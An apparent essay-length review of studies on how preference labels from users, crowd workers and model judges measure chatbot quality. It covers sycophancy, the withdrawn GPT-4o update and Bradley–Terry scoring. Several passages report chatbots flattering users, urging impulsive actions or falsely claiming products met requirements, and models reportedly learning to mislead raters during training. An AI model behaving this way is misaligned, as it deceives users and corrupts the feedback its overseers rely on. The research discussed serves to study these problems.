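If we treat the alpha of 0.11 as the reliability of one reader, the average of three readers has a reliability of 0.27, and its expected correlation with any other measure is at most $\sqrt{0.27}$, or about 0.52. The observed 0.32 is about 62% of that limit, so a very large panel of similar readers might have reached a correlation of about 0.62, close to GPT-4's 0.59. This rough calculation assumes that the 0.32 is based on the three readers' average, but it suggests that GPT-4 may have done better mainly because its ratings were less noisy, not because it understood the participants better.

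The participants acted out an emotion and a situation they had been assigned. They knew what it was like to take part in the conversation but, unlike ordinary users, had no real problem to solve. The gap might be wider for people asking about their own lives, since they would know more that a reader couldn't see.

A more recent study of outside readers leaves that question open. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rate them on 18 qualities from the perspective of the person looking for a film. The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that came from differences between conversations. For accuracy and satisfaction, reliability was 0.30 for one worker and 0.69 for the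 average rating of about five workers. For humanness, it was 0.12 and 0.41.

Part of the contrast may come from the conversations. Every recommender was a person, so raters may have had little difference in humanness to detect. Müller and colleagues also found a halo effect: workers who liked a conversation in one respect tended to like it in most others. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system were especially closely linked.

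These findings concern the reliability of the workers' ratings. The researchers couldn't test validity because they had no ratings from the people who had been looking for films. Those people might have shown the same halo effect when rating their own conversations. Or they might have hated a recommendation that all five workers thought was excellent, perhaps because they had already seen the film.

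### Guessing from a profile

Dong and colleagues had crowd workers and GPT-4 guess survey respondents' answers from the respondents' profiles. The majority guess of three workers was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4's guess 62.3%, a difference of three questions out of 300. Both did better when they were confident, with GPT-4 getting 38 of 48 right and the workers 30 of 42. These 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 has long been superseded.

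These were opinion questions, not choices between chatbot responses. No answer to an opinion question is better for everybody, so an outsider has to rely on the profile. But one of two chatbot responses may be plainly worse, whoever the user is.

GPT-4 did better when Dong and colleagues had it predict which response participants in PRISM, the collection of slider ratings, had preferred. It was right 72.8% of the time, but the participant's profile seems to have contributed almost nothing. Accuracy was still about 73% when the profile gave only the person's religion, whereas the same change lowered accuracy on the survey questions from 63% to 59%. Dong and colleagues suggest that many of the PRISM pairs differed so much in quality that the better response was obvious whoever the user was. An outsider can therefore often match users' choices without understanding the users, so high average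 accuracy is weak evidence of insight into any one person.

A harder test is to predict someone's choice when it differs from other people's. In *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of responses from Anthropic's RLHF data and could also answer "neutral". The researchers then gave language models some of one annotator's earlier choices and explanations, and asked them to predict that annotator's next choice. In the best case, this raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points. Examples from a different annotator helped much less, so the models had apparently learned something about the individual.

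Annotators disagreed with their group on roughly a fifth of the items. On those items, the models predicted the annotator's exact answer about 36% of the time, whereas a judge that always predicted the group's answer would never have been right. Overall, the models did no better than guessing each annotator's most common answer. The annotators were outsiders, so He and colleagues were predicting raters' preferences, not those of the people who wrote the prompts.

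### How well models predict users' own labels

The largest test with real users comes from a Chinese AI assistant. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had 26 language models predict whether users had reacted well or badly to 2,000 responses, half of each kind. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate, at 75.3%. It identified 89.1% of the good reactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 predicted a good reaction to nearly every response and identified just 11.6% of the bad reactions. The models may have missed complaints about wordiness or a cold tone, for example, which are harder to spot than a factual mistake.

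Hong and colleagues also trained a model on about 17,000 other responses that users had labelled. Its overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 77.2%, but it caught 72.4% of the bad reactions. Prompting five of the existing models to infer what kind of person the user was before judging raised their accuracy by 4.5 points on average. The conversations evidently contain some clues about the user that models don't otherwise use.

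Even these labels aren't all direct reports from users. Hong and colleagues found only 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 conversations, so they also treated some behaviour as a sign of dissatisfaction, such as repeating a question or replying too fast to have read the response. But someone who repeats a question may just want another version of the answer. The researchers then used language models to screen the negative examples for credibility, which may have removed complaints that only the user could have explained.

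Users who can explain their reactions sometimes object to things that a model judge wouldn't look for. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes research reports tailored to the reader. It infers a profile from papers the reader chooses, then suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on metrics. When a model judge compared personalised suggestions with generic ones for invented users, it picked the personalised ones more than 90% of the time, but five real users in a pilot liked both kinds about equally.

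Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers who used the tool for their own questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its output but pointed out nine common problems that the automatic tests had missed. For example, the tool sometimes took an interest from one paper and applied it to all of a person's work. The team then gave four model judges the same papers and reports and had them predict which outputs participants had liked. None of the judges did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

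*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests choices between two responses more directly. In the study, 87 people compared responses written with and without stored facts about them. The table shows how often different judges picked the participant's favourite in the 291 cases where the participant called one response "much better".

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always picks the response without stored facts | 55.0% |
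| Existing reward model, shown the stored facts | 52.9% |
| Same reward model, not shown the stored facts | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2, given written criteria | 59.6% |
| Reward model fitted to other participants' choices | 72.8% |

The paper's introduction gives 59.6% for the direct judge, but its detailed results give 58.1%. Either way, the judge did little better than a rule that ignores the responses. Giving the existing reward model more information about the user made it less accurate, because it then favoured responses that used that information. Information that someone works best at noon may not show whether they want a chatbot to mention it.

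The fitted reward model did much better, even though it had seen no earlier choices by the people it was tested on. It learned a weight for each of about a dozen features, and the two strongest signs that someone would prefer the personalised response were that it had more headings and was longer. The model still reached 67.0% when it used only response features unrelated to stored facts, so much of its success came from learning what users in general like. The rest came from adding features such as whether the stored facts were relevant.

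Human outside raters may favour personalised responses less than model judges do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human annotators judged personalised responses no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges gave them inflated scores. But the people whose details went into those responses didn't rate them, so we don't know whether the annotators' or the models' judgments were closer to those people's preferences.

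Model judges can also disagree with people who have no extra information. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) had 94 people and five models rate GPT-5's responses to 90 scenarios involving private information. They call the participants users, but the scenarios came from an existing test set, not from the participants' own prompts. The participants reported their own views of privacy and helpfulness.

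The models agreed with one another far more than the participants did, with an alpha of 0.78 against 0.36, but the correlations between each model's average ratings and the participants' ranged from 0.24 to 0.68. Disagreement between participants probably explains only part of why these correlations fell below 1. By the formula above, the average of five participants would have a reliability of about 0.74, which would allow correlations of up to about 0.86.

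In one scenario, GPT-5 had to reply to a woman who wanted job-hunting tips, but wrote about someone else's upcoming interview instead. Four of five participants noticed, but all five models judging the response called it helpful every time. The models had the same information as the participants, so a lack of information about the user doesn't explain every error by a judge. Several of the models were, however, small even by 2025 standards, and newer ones might notice such an obvious mistake.

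### Why a perfect judge would still miss some choices

No outsider can match every label if users don't always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who again expressed a strong preference after three days favoured the same response 73.9% of the time. The paper describes the fitted reward model's 72.8% as approaching this level, which may suggest the model had almost nothing left to learn.

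But a judge can sometimes predict a user's label better than the user can repeat it. As explained earlier, this repeat rate could mean that each user has a favourite and picks it about 85% of the time. A judge that always knew the favourite would then match 85% of the labels, and the fitted model would still be about 12 points below that limit.

The limit is lower if users have no preference in some pairs. They would repeat their choices at the same rate if they had a fixed favourite in 48% of pairs and chose at random in the rest. The best possible judge would then be right about all of the first group and half of the second, or 74% in total. In that case, the fitted model was almost as good as any judge could be, but the retest can't show which limit applies.

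Other studies may have similar limits that nobody has measured. Dong and colleagues compared their outsiders' guesses with a single answer from each survey respondent, and some respondents might have answered differently a week later. The outsiders may therefore have understood the respondents somewhat better than the 63.3% figure suggests.

### When an outsider may be the better judge

So far, the user's label has served as the standard. That makes sense if the target is what the user prefers, but a developer may care more about whether a response is true or good for the user. People usually ask a chatbot about a drug dose because they don't know the answer. A pharmacist can spot a dangerous mistake in a response that the user found clear and reassuring, and that the user might discover only after taking the drug. Neither of them has seen the drug's effect when they judge the response, but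 the pharmacist's training partly makes up for that.

The same can be true of emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Compared with the ordinary responses, the friend responses more often endorsed the poster's view of events and offered fewer other ways to see them, while the therapist responses did the opposite.

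The researchers then asked 94 adults without clinical training to rate some of the responses. These raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also looked for specific behaviours, including endorsement. Two raters from a counselling programme had both marked some form of endorsement in 30 instances. A majority vote of the untrained raters caught only 18 of these, even though the questionnaire asked about endorsement directly.

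This is evidence that training helps people recognise endorsement, but it has several weaknesses. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also often disagreed about endorsement (kappa 0.40), so the 30 instances on which both agreed may have been unusually clear. Despite the paper's title, the untrained raters weren't the people who had written the posts, so the study shows what lay outsiders miss, which may not be what someone seeking support would miss.

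The researchers also didn't test whether endorsement hurt anyone. Chi and colleagues accept that it can be appropriate, for example when someone has been treated unfairly. A counsellor can see that a response takes the writer's side in a quarrel with her sister, but can't tell from one post whether the writer is right. The writer knows more about what happened, but she may be the least able to judge it fairly.

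Outsiders may have less reason than users to reward flattery, but this study suggests they can still fail to notice it. They also need to know what to look for. A developer could ask users which response met their need and experts whether the advice was sound. A typical contractor may struggle to answer either question because they lack the user's knowledge of the situation and the expert's knowledge of the subject.

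## Whether a choice records a feeling or a judgement

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot to review her plan for a second branch, and it shows her two responses. The first calls the plan bold and well thought out. The second points out that rent would take more than half of her forecast sales. She enjoys the first response but can see the second is the better review. She expects the first to help her more today, because she is pitching to a bank in an hour and needs confidence. But she wouldn't want the chatbot to flatter everyone like this, because her brother is about to ask it where to put his savings.

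The rater can choose only one response. She may pick the first because she liked it or expected to benefit from it, or the second because she judged it better or wanted chatbots to answer that way. Self-reports of emotion are less ambiguous, because a speaker who rates how excited she felt doesn't also have to decide whether the excitement was justified or good for her.

### Three accounts of preference

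Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that a preference is a total comparative evaluation. You prefer one thing to another if you rank it higher after considering everything that matters to you, and liking is only one of those things. On this account, a label measures the café owner's preference if she weighs her enjoyment, the accuracy of the review and her pitch to the bank, then clicks on the response she ranks higher. A rater who clicks after a quick skim may not have formed a preference.

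Her wish about how chatbots should treat other people doesn't fit easily into that ranking, because the wish is about a general policy and the click is a choice between two texts. She could prefer to receive this one piece of flattery and still prefer a chatbot that doesn't flatter, without contradicting herself.

Another account treats preference as a feeling of liking. In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people can like something before they have worked out anything about it. In one experiment he described, people saw shapes too briefly to recognise them later, but still tended to like them more than new shapes. If preference labels record such feelings, they are similar to self-reports of emotion, and a factual error in the preferred response doesn't make the label wrong.

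Many economists use a thinner idea of preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to study what consumers buy without assuming anything about their minds. In the theory of revealed preference, someone who takes tea when she could have had coffee has revealed a preference for tea. Her choices can be inconsistent, but a consistent set of choices can't misreport her preference, because the pattern of choices is all that "preference" means. This definition is enough for a developer who only wants to predict clicks, but it gives no grounds for saying that the café owner picked the flattering review for a bad reason.

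The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people often choose something other than what they would like for themselves. *Rational Fools* (1977) includes a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large one. The first boy says he would have taken the small one, which is the one he got. If he had chosen first, an observer would have concluded that he preferred small apples, when he was only being polite. Anthropic similarly told its workers to pick a polite refusal over a rude answer they might have enjoyed.

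In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen described a dinner guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices look inconsistent, although her taste in fruit is the same in both cases. A defender of revealed preference can reply that "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple" are different options. But an observer can't tell from her choices alone that being the last apple matters and being on the left of the bowl doesn't, because that requires knowing something about her reasons.

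A rater may prefer accurate answers and still pick an invented flight price over an honest admission of ignorance, because she believes the price is real. On Hausman's account, her choice does not express her preference. Under revealed preference, the choice still counts as her preference, and if preference is a feeling, the choice may accurately report what she liked. So the evidence on what sways raters counts against preference labels only if the labels are meant to record more than what raters chose or liked.

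### When raters have to give reasons

Some labelling tasks require raters to explain their choices, as the annotators in the *PersonaJudge* study did. Written reasons make careless work easier to spot, and writing them might lead raters to give a considered judgment instead of a first reaction. But experiments from the early 1990s suggest that explaining a choice can also change it, sometimes for the worse.

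In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was only 0.11.

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let students choose a poster to take home. Of those who had first written about why they liked or disliked the posters, 36% chose a humorous one, compared with 5% of those who had not. All the other students chose a reproduction of a painting. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others.

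The researchers' explanation is that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, then choose accordingly. It may be easier to say what is funny about a photograph of a cat than why a Monet is pleasant to look at. Similarly, a rater can easily write that a response has clear headings or covers more points, but may struggle to say why it feels condescending. If so, requiring an explanation would favour responses whose merits are easy to list.

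Both experiments involved fewer than 50 students, and neither involved judging text. The students also gave their reasons before choosing, whereas many labelling tasks ask for an explanation afterwards. Writing an explanation afterwards can't alter the choice, but a rater who expects to write one may pick the response that is easier to defend. Itamar Simonson found a similar effect in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), where adding an inferior product that made one of the others look good affected people's choices more when they expected to justify them.

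A label meant to capture a user's impression of a response is probably better without a written justification, or with one that the rater doesn't expect. Unlike the jam tasters, a rater who checks a calculation or a legal argument has reasoning to work through, and doing so is part of judging it properly.

### Confident answers and missed errors

People say they care about correct answers. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users, how they judge output when trying a model themselves. Correctness was the most common criterion, chosen by 92%, followed by clarity (59%) and fit with their own work (41%). Studies of what raters actually reward find that correctness matters less than this survey suggests.

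For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowd workers mark errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group score the same texts for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This result alone doesn't show whether the second group missed the factual errors or noticed them and didn't mind.

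A second experiment suggests that raters often don't notice. The researchers told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, had crowd workers mark the errors, and compared those marks with their own more careful checks of a sample. Workers missed factual errors in both styles, and missed more when the writing was assertive. The workers had been told to look for errors, so this was a failure of judgment and not just a matter of taste. The researchers acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased.

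Assertiveness was also strongly correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but assertive writing may not have caused the higher scores. Models may write more assertively when their answers are correct. Telling models to be cautious also raised their refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, which could account for some of the low scores that cautious writing received.

Another of the paper's tests shows how a general impression can affect a specific judgment. Workers sometimes saw a response written for a different prompt. They marked more factual errors in these responses, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a response's facts any less true. Asking raters "Which is more accurate?" instead of "Which do you like?" may therefore not keep their dislike of a response out of their answers.

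Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training could make this problem worse. People had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a short program. After RLHF, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, depending on the task and the source of the training scores, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

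That finding now looks doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The bugs they describe are in the training, so they don't obviously affect a more modest result from before RLHF, that people who read the model's arguments about the passages accepted 41% to 47% of a set of wrong answers. These people had limited time and earned more for being right. Preference raters also have limited time, and a wrong answer that convinces them will get the same label as a right one.

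### Agreement and flattery

Raters can also prefer a response because it is sycophantic, for example because it agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 of Anthropic's preference labels. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, then calculated how well each feature predicted the worker's choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors.

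The effect was not large, however. No feature changed the chance that a worker would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful responses also had an advantage. Agreeing with users is also sometimes right, such as when someone says that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid before measuring how far the responses agreed with it. They applied this to Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena (a public site where people enter a prompt and vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (choices by annotators in five countries). The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

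| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often appropriate, which undermines the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. But their overall figures are compatible with Sharma and colleagues' result. The two responses were equally agreeable in most pairs from two of the collections and in about 40% of Anthropic's. Excluding those ties, Anthropic's workers preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time, which is similar in size to the effect Sharma and colleagues found, up to 6 points above 50%. The newer study mainly changes the interpretation,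 because some of the agreement that workers preferred was appropriate.

The bottom row is the most troubling. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, they clearly favoured the more validating response, while raters in the other two collections showed little or no such preference. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own prompts, and may have cared more about being right than the other raters did. But the collections also differ in their prompts and responses, and some groups of claims may be small, since the analysis included any group with more than 100 examples.

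Experiments can test the effect of agreement more directly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove. People who got the endorsing version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. They also felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

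Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so agreement seems to have affected their judgment of the response as well as their liking for it. Similarly, a café owner who believes in her plan may sincerely think that a reviewer who praises it has understood it best. Asking raters for a judgment instead of a feeling may therefore not solve the problem, because they may not recognise the flattery as flattery.

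Some of the people in these conversations may have been in the right, in which case the endorsing chatbot deserved its higher rating. Cheng and colleagues addressed this possibility in two other experiments, with 1,605 people in total. Participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and they still rated the endorsing response higher. The response's style, whether warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, had no detectable effect on these quality ratings, which suggests that participants were responding to the endorsement and not merely to a friendly tone.

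Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions of a model that had been given different instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement. Its users rated their satisfaction at 3.76 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, and they found it less respectful. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version to change its answers. After this pressure, the objective version answered correctly 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version.

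This doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no agreed answers and nobody in the discussions saw the accuracy test. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the model expressed it. In another study, 198 people used the same versions of the model to improve their emails, and the final drafts were about equally good whichever version they used.

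More flattery doesn't always bring more approval. Naveed and Fain also tested two deliberately sycophantic versions, and neither scored significantly higher than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Quality ratings rose as responses became more supportive but fell once the responses became sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, so part of the effect they found may come from people disliking disapproval. These results suggest that raters are more likely to mark down a response for criticising them than to reward one for excessive flattery.

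### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this signal, together with other changes, had probably weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

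A thumbs-up rates a single response, so it isn't quite a preference label. But before the release, OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and looked at their choices in side-by-side comparisons, their ratings, and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, although none of those tests measured sycophancy.

Those ratings may have been valid if they were meant to record what users enjoyed at the time. But they failed as evidence that the update was good for users, which is how OpenAI used them when deciding to go ahead.

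The only warning in OpenAI's account came from expert testers who said that the model "felt" slightly off. They couldn't point to a failed test, and OpenAI overruled them. So a considered judgment isn't always more reliable than a feeling. The testers' feelings came from long experience with these models and from knowing well how OpenAI wanted them to behave. A user who has just been flattered by a single answer has much less to go on.

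### What people expect from a model

People's opinion of a model can also depend on what they have heard about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first read a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. They then used the model to produce an image, a message to an employer and some humorous acronyms.

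Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The model's true strength affected the quality of what people produced, but its description had no detectable effect.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted changes in people's impressions of the model. These changes correlated at about 0.5 with whether the model had met people's expectations, but hardly at all with the quality of their finished work (−0.01 for one measure of their impressions and 0.11 for the other). The researchers conclude that users' ratings, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, may measure "expectation management at least as much as model capability".

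This goes further than the experiment can support. Participants rated one model whose name they thought they knew, whereas raters who compare two responses usually don't know which model wrote either. People who say a model exceeded their expectations are also likely to say their opinion of it has improved, because the two questions overlap, even though the researchers asked them at different times and on different scales. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Quality was therefore hard to measure, and the experiment could have missed a modest link between quality and people's impressions.

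The results are more directly relevant to ratings people give during ordinary use, when they know which model they are talking to. A thumbs-down for a new model might mean that the response was bad, or only that the user expected more after the launch announcement.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

OpenAI said in its first statement about the withdrawn update that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One remedy would be to ask people for ratings later, once they know how things turned out. The café owner might rate the flattering review highly on the day and much lower after a year of losses.

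*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an imaginary online shop. The researchers trained two versions of a chatbot to advise customers, both using a language model's choices between pairs of conversations. For one version, the language model saw a simulated outcome before choosing, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed. The researchers had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had found out whether their purchase met the requirement.

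| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once (1–5) | Rating afterwards (1–5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgments made after seeing an outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, although one was much worse at helping people get what they needed. In an example from the paper, the chatbot trained on immediate judgments answered that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The other chatbot correctly answered that none of the options had it.

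Liang and colleagues explain the difference with a model of what each rating measures. Let $U(s)$ be how well things turn out for the customer if the facts are $s$. A customer who hasn't seen the outcome has to average over the possibilities, using her own beliefs $b(s)$. A rating based on a simulated outcome uses probabilities $P(s)$ that don't depend on what the chatbot told her. In simplified form:

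$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{later}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

Suppose that a television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot has made her 90% sure that it does, she values the purchase at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the real chance is 20%, the purchase's expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A chatbot can raise the first figure, but not the second, by changing her beliefs without finding her a better television.

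In this model, the later rating is more accurate because $U$ is the same in both formulas, so the customer is answering the same question with better information. The experiment fits the model well because the researchers told people what they needed, and a television either met the requirement or didn't. But nobody spent their own money, so real buyers might react more strongly, or find reasons to be happy with what they had bought.

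A decision can change what a person values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't fully judge some choices in advance, such as whether to have a child, because the experience will change their preferences. The café owner might lose money on her second branch but discover that she loves running it, and end up grateful for the flattery. Her later rating would reflect new standards rather than correct a false belief she held on the day, and it isn't obvious that the new standards should count for more.

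Ratings made in hindsight also mix the quality of advice with luck. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had people judge medical and gambling decisions. Participants rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well, even though they had all the information the decision-maker had. A developer who collected ratings only after the outcome was known might therefore penalise a chatbot for recommending a sensible investment that failed. Averaging over many cases or simulating several possible outcomes would reduce the effect of luck.

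Later reports are not always a better guide to how something felt. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water became slightly warmer. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total. They seem to have judged it by how it ended. A developer who wants to know whether a conversation was pleasant while it lasted could therefore get a less accurate answer by waiting for people's considered opinion.

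A chatbot's advice can affect the later rating too. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants whom the chatbot had endorsed became more convinced that they were right. If a friendship then ended, they might well blame the friend and still think the advice had been good. Unlike Liang and colleagues' customers, people in a quarrel often have no plain fact to check the chatbot against.

People also learn mostly about the option they chose. In the shopping experiment, those who decided not to buy received no new information before their second rating. Similarly, if the critical review persuades the café owner to drop her plan, she will never find out how the second branch would have done, and a year later she will have little more information than she had at the time.

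## How choices become scores, and what the scores lose

Suppose the café owner clicks on the flattering review. Whatever her reasons, the data for training a reward model normally contain only the prompt, the two responses and her choice. Developers usually turn many such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives responses A and B scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and links the gap between them to the chance that a rater picks A:

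$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's score is 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 3 points higher, 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these chances. The gap can also be calculated from the choices. If a share $p$ of choices favour A, the gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so when 80% favour A, it is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

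A reward model works out each score from the text of the prompt and response. Training adjusts the model to reduce a total called the loss, which adds up one term for every label:

$$L = \sum_{\text{labels}} \ln\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

A label adds little to the loss if the chosen response already scores much higher than the other, and a lot if it scores much lower. Each label therefore pushes the gap between the two scores toward the rater's choice, and the size of the push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Suppose 80 of 100 labels favour A, and the model gives A a probability $P$ of being chosen. The 80 pushes of size $1-P$ toward A balance the 20 pushes of size $P$ toward B when $P$ is 0.8.

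People often read the scores as estimates of hidden utilities. On this reading, each response has a true value, which a rater perceives with some random error before picking the response that seems better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to errors that follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. The size of the errors sets the unit of measurement. If raters became more careful and 90% of them picked A instead of 80%, the gap between the two scores would grow from 1.39 to 2.20, although neither response had changed.

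This reading assumes that all raters share one scale of value, so they would agree if nobody made errors. It also assumes that their errors are independent and that they all understood the question the same way. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reading makes raters interchangeable, because any disagreement between them counts as noise.

### Three groups of raters with the same score

The table shows three invented groups. In each, 80% of choices favour A.

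| Raters | Score gap | Two different raters agree | One rater gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.8 | 1.39 | 68% | 68% |
| 80% always pick A and 20% always pick B | 1.39 | 68% | 100% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% toss a coin | 1.39 | 68% | 80% |

A developer might want to treat these groups differently. In the first, everyone leans towards A, and more labels would confirm it. In the second, a fifth of people firmly prefer B, so a chatbot that always gives A will keep disappointing them. In the third, nobody prefers B, so giving everyone A does no harm. The Bradley–Terry model fits all three groups perfectly, even though its assumptions about raters hold only for the first. So a good fit doesn't show that the scores measure a shared preference.

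Comparisons among several responses can expose a false assumption in the model. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 2.77, and the model predicts that A will beat C 94% of the time. If raters instead have firm but conflicting rankings, A could beat C anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time. A result of 65% would therefore show that the model was wrong, while 94% would be consistent with either explanation.

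Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result. If raters are anonymous, answer once and have to pick a side, their choices show what share favours each response, but not why raters disagree. When 80% of choices favour A, up to 40% could come from people with no preference. A "no preference" option would show how many such people there are, and asking raters again would show how much of the disagreement lasts. To measure the lasting part, they take the rate at which two raters disagree and subtract the rate at which one rater contradicts their own earlier answer. The difference is 0 percentage points in the first group, 32 in the second and 12 in the third.

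Both remedies rely on assumptions about how raters behave. Raters who remember their first answer will appear to have firmer preferences than they do. The proof also assumes that raters with no preference choose at random with equal odds. If they tend to pick the longer response instead, even the overall share is misleading.

### Why a minority's strong interest can disappear

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that when a reward model is trained on pooled choices from different hidden contexts, its scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders responses by their average chance of being chosen over the others.

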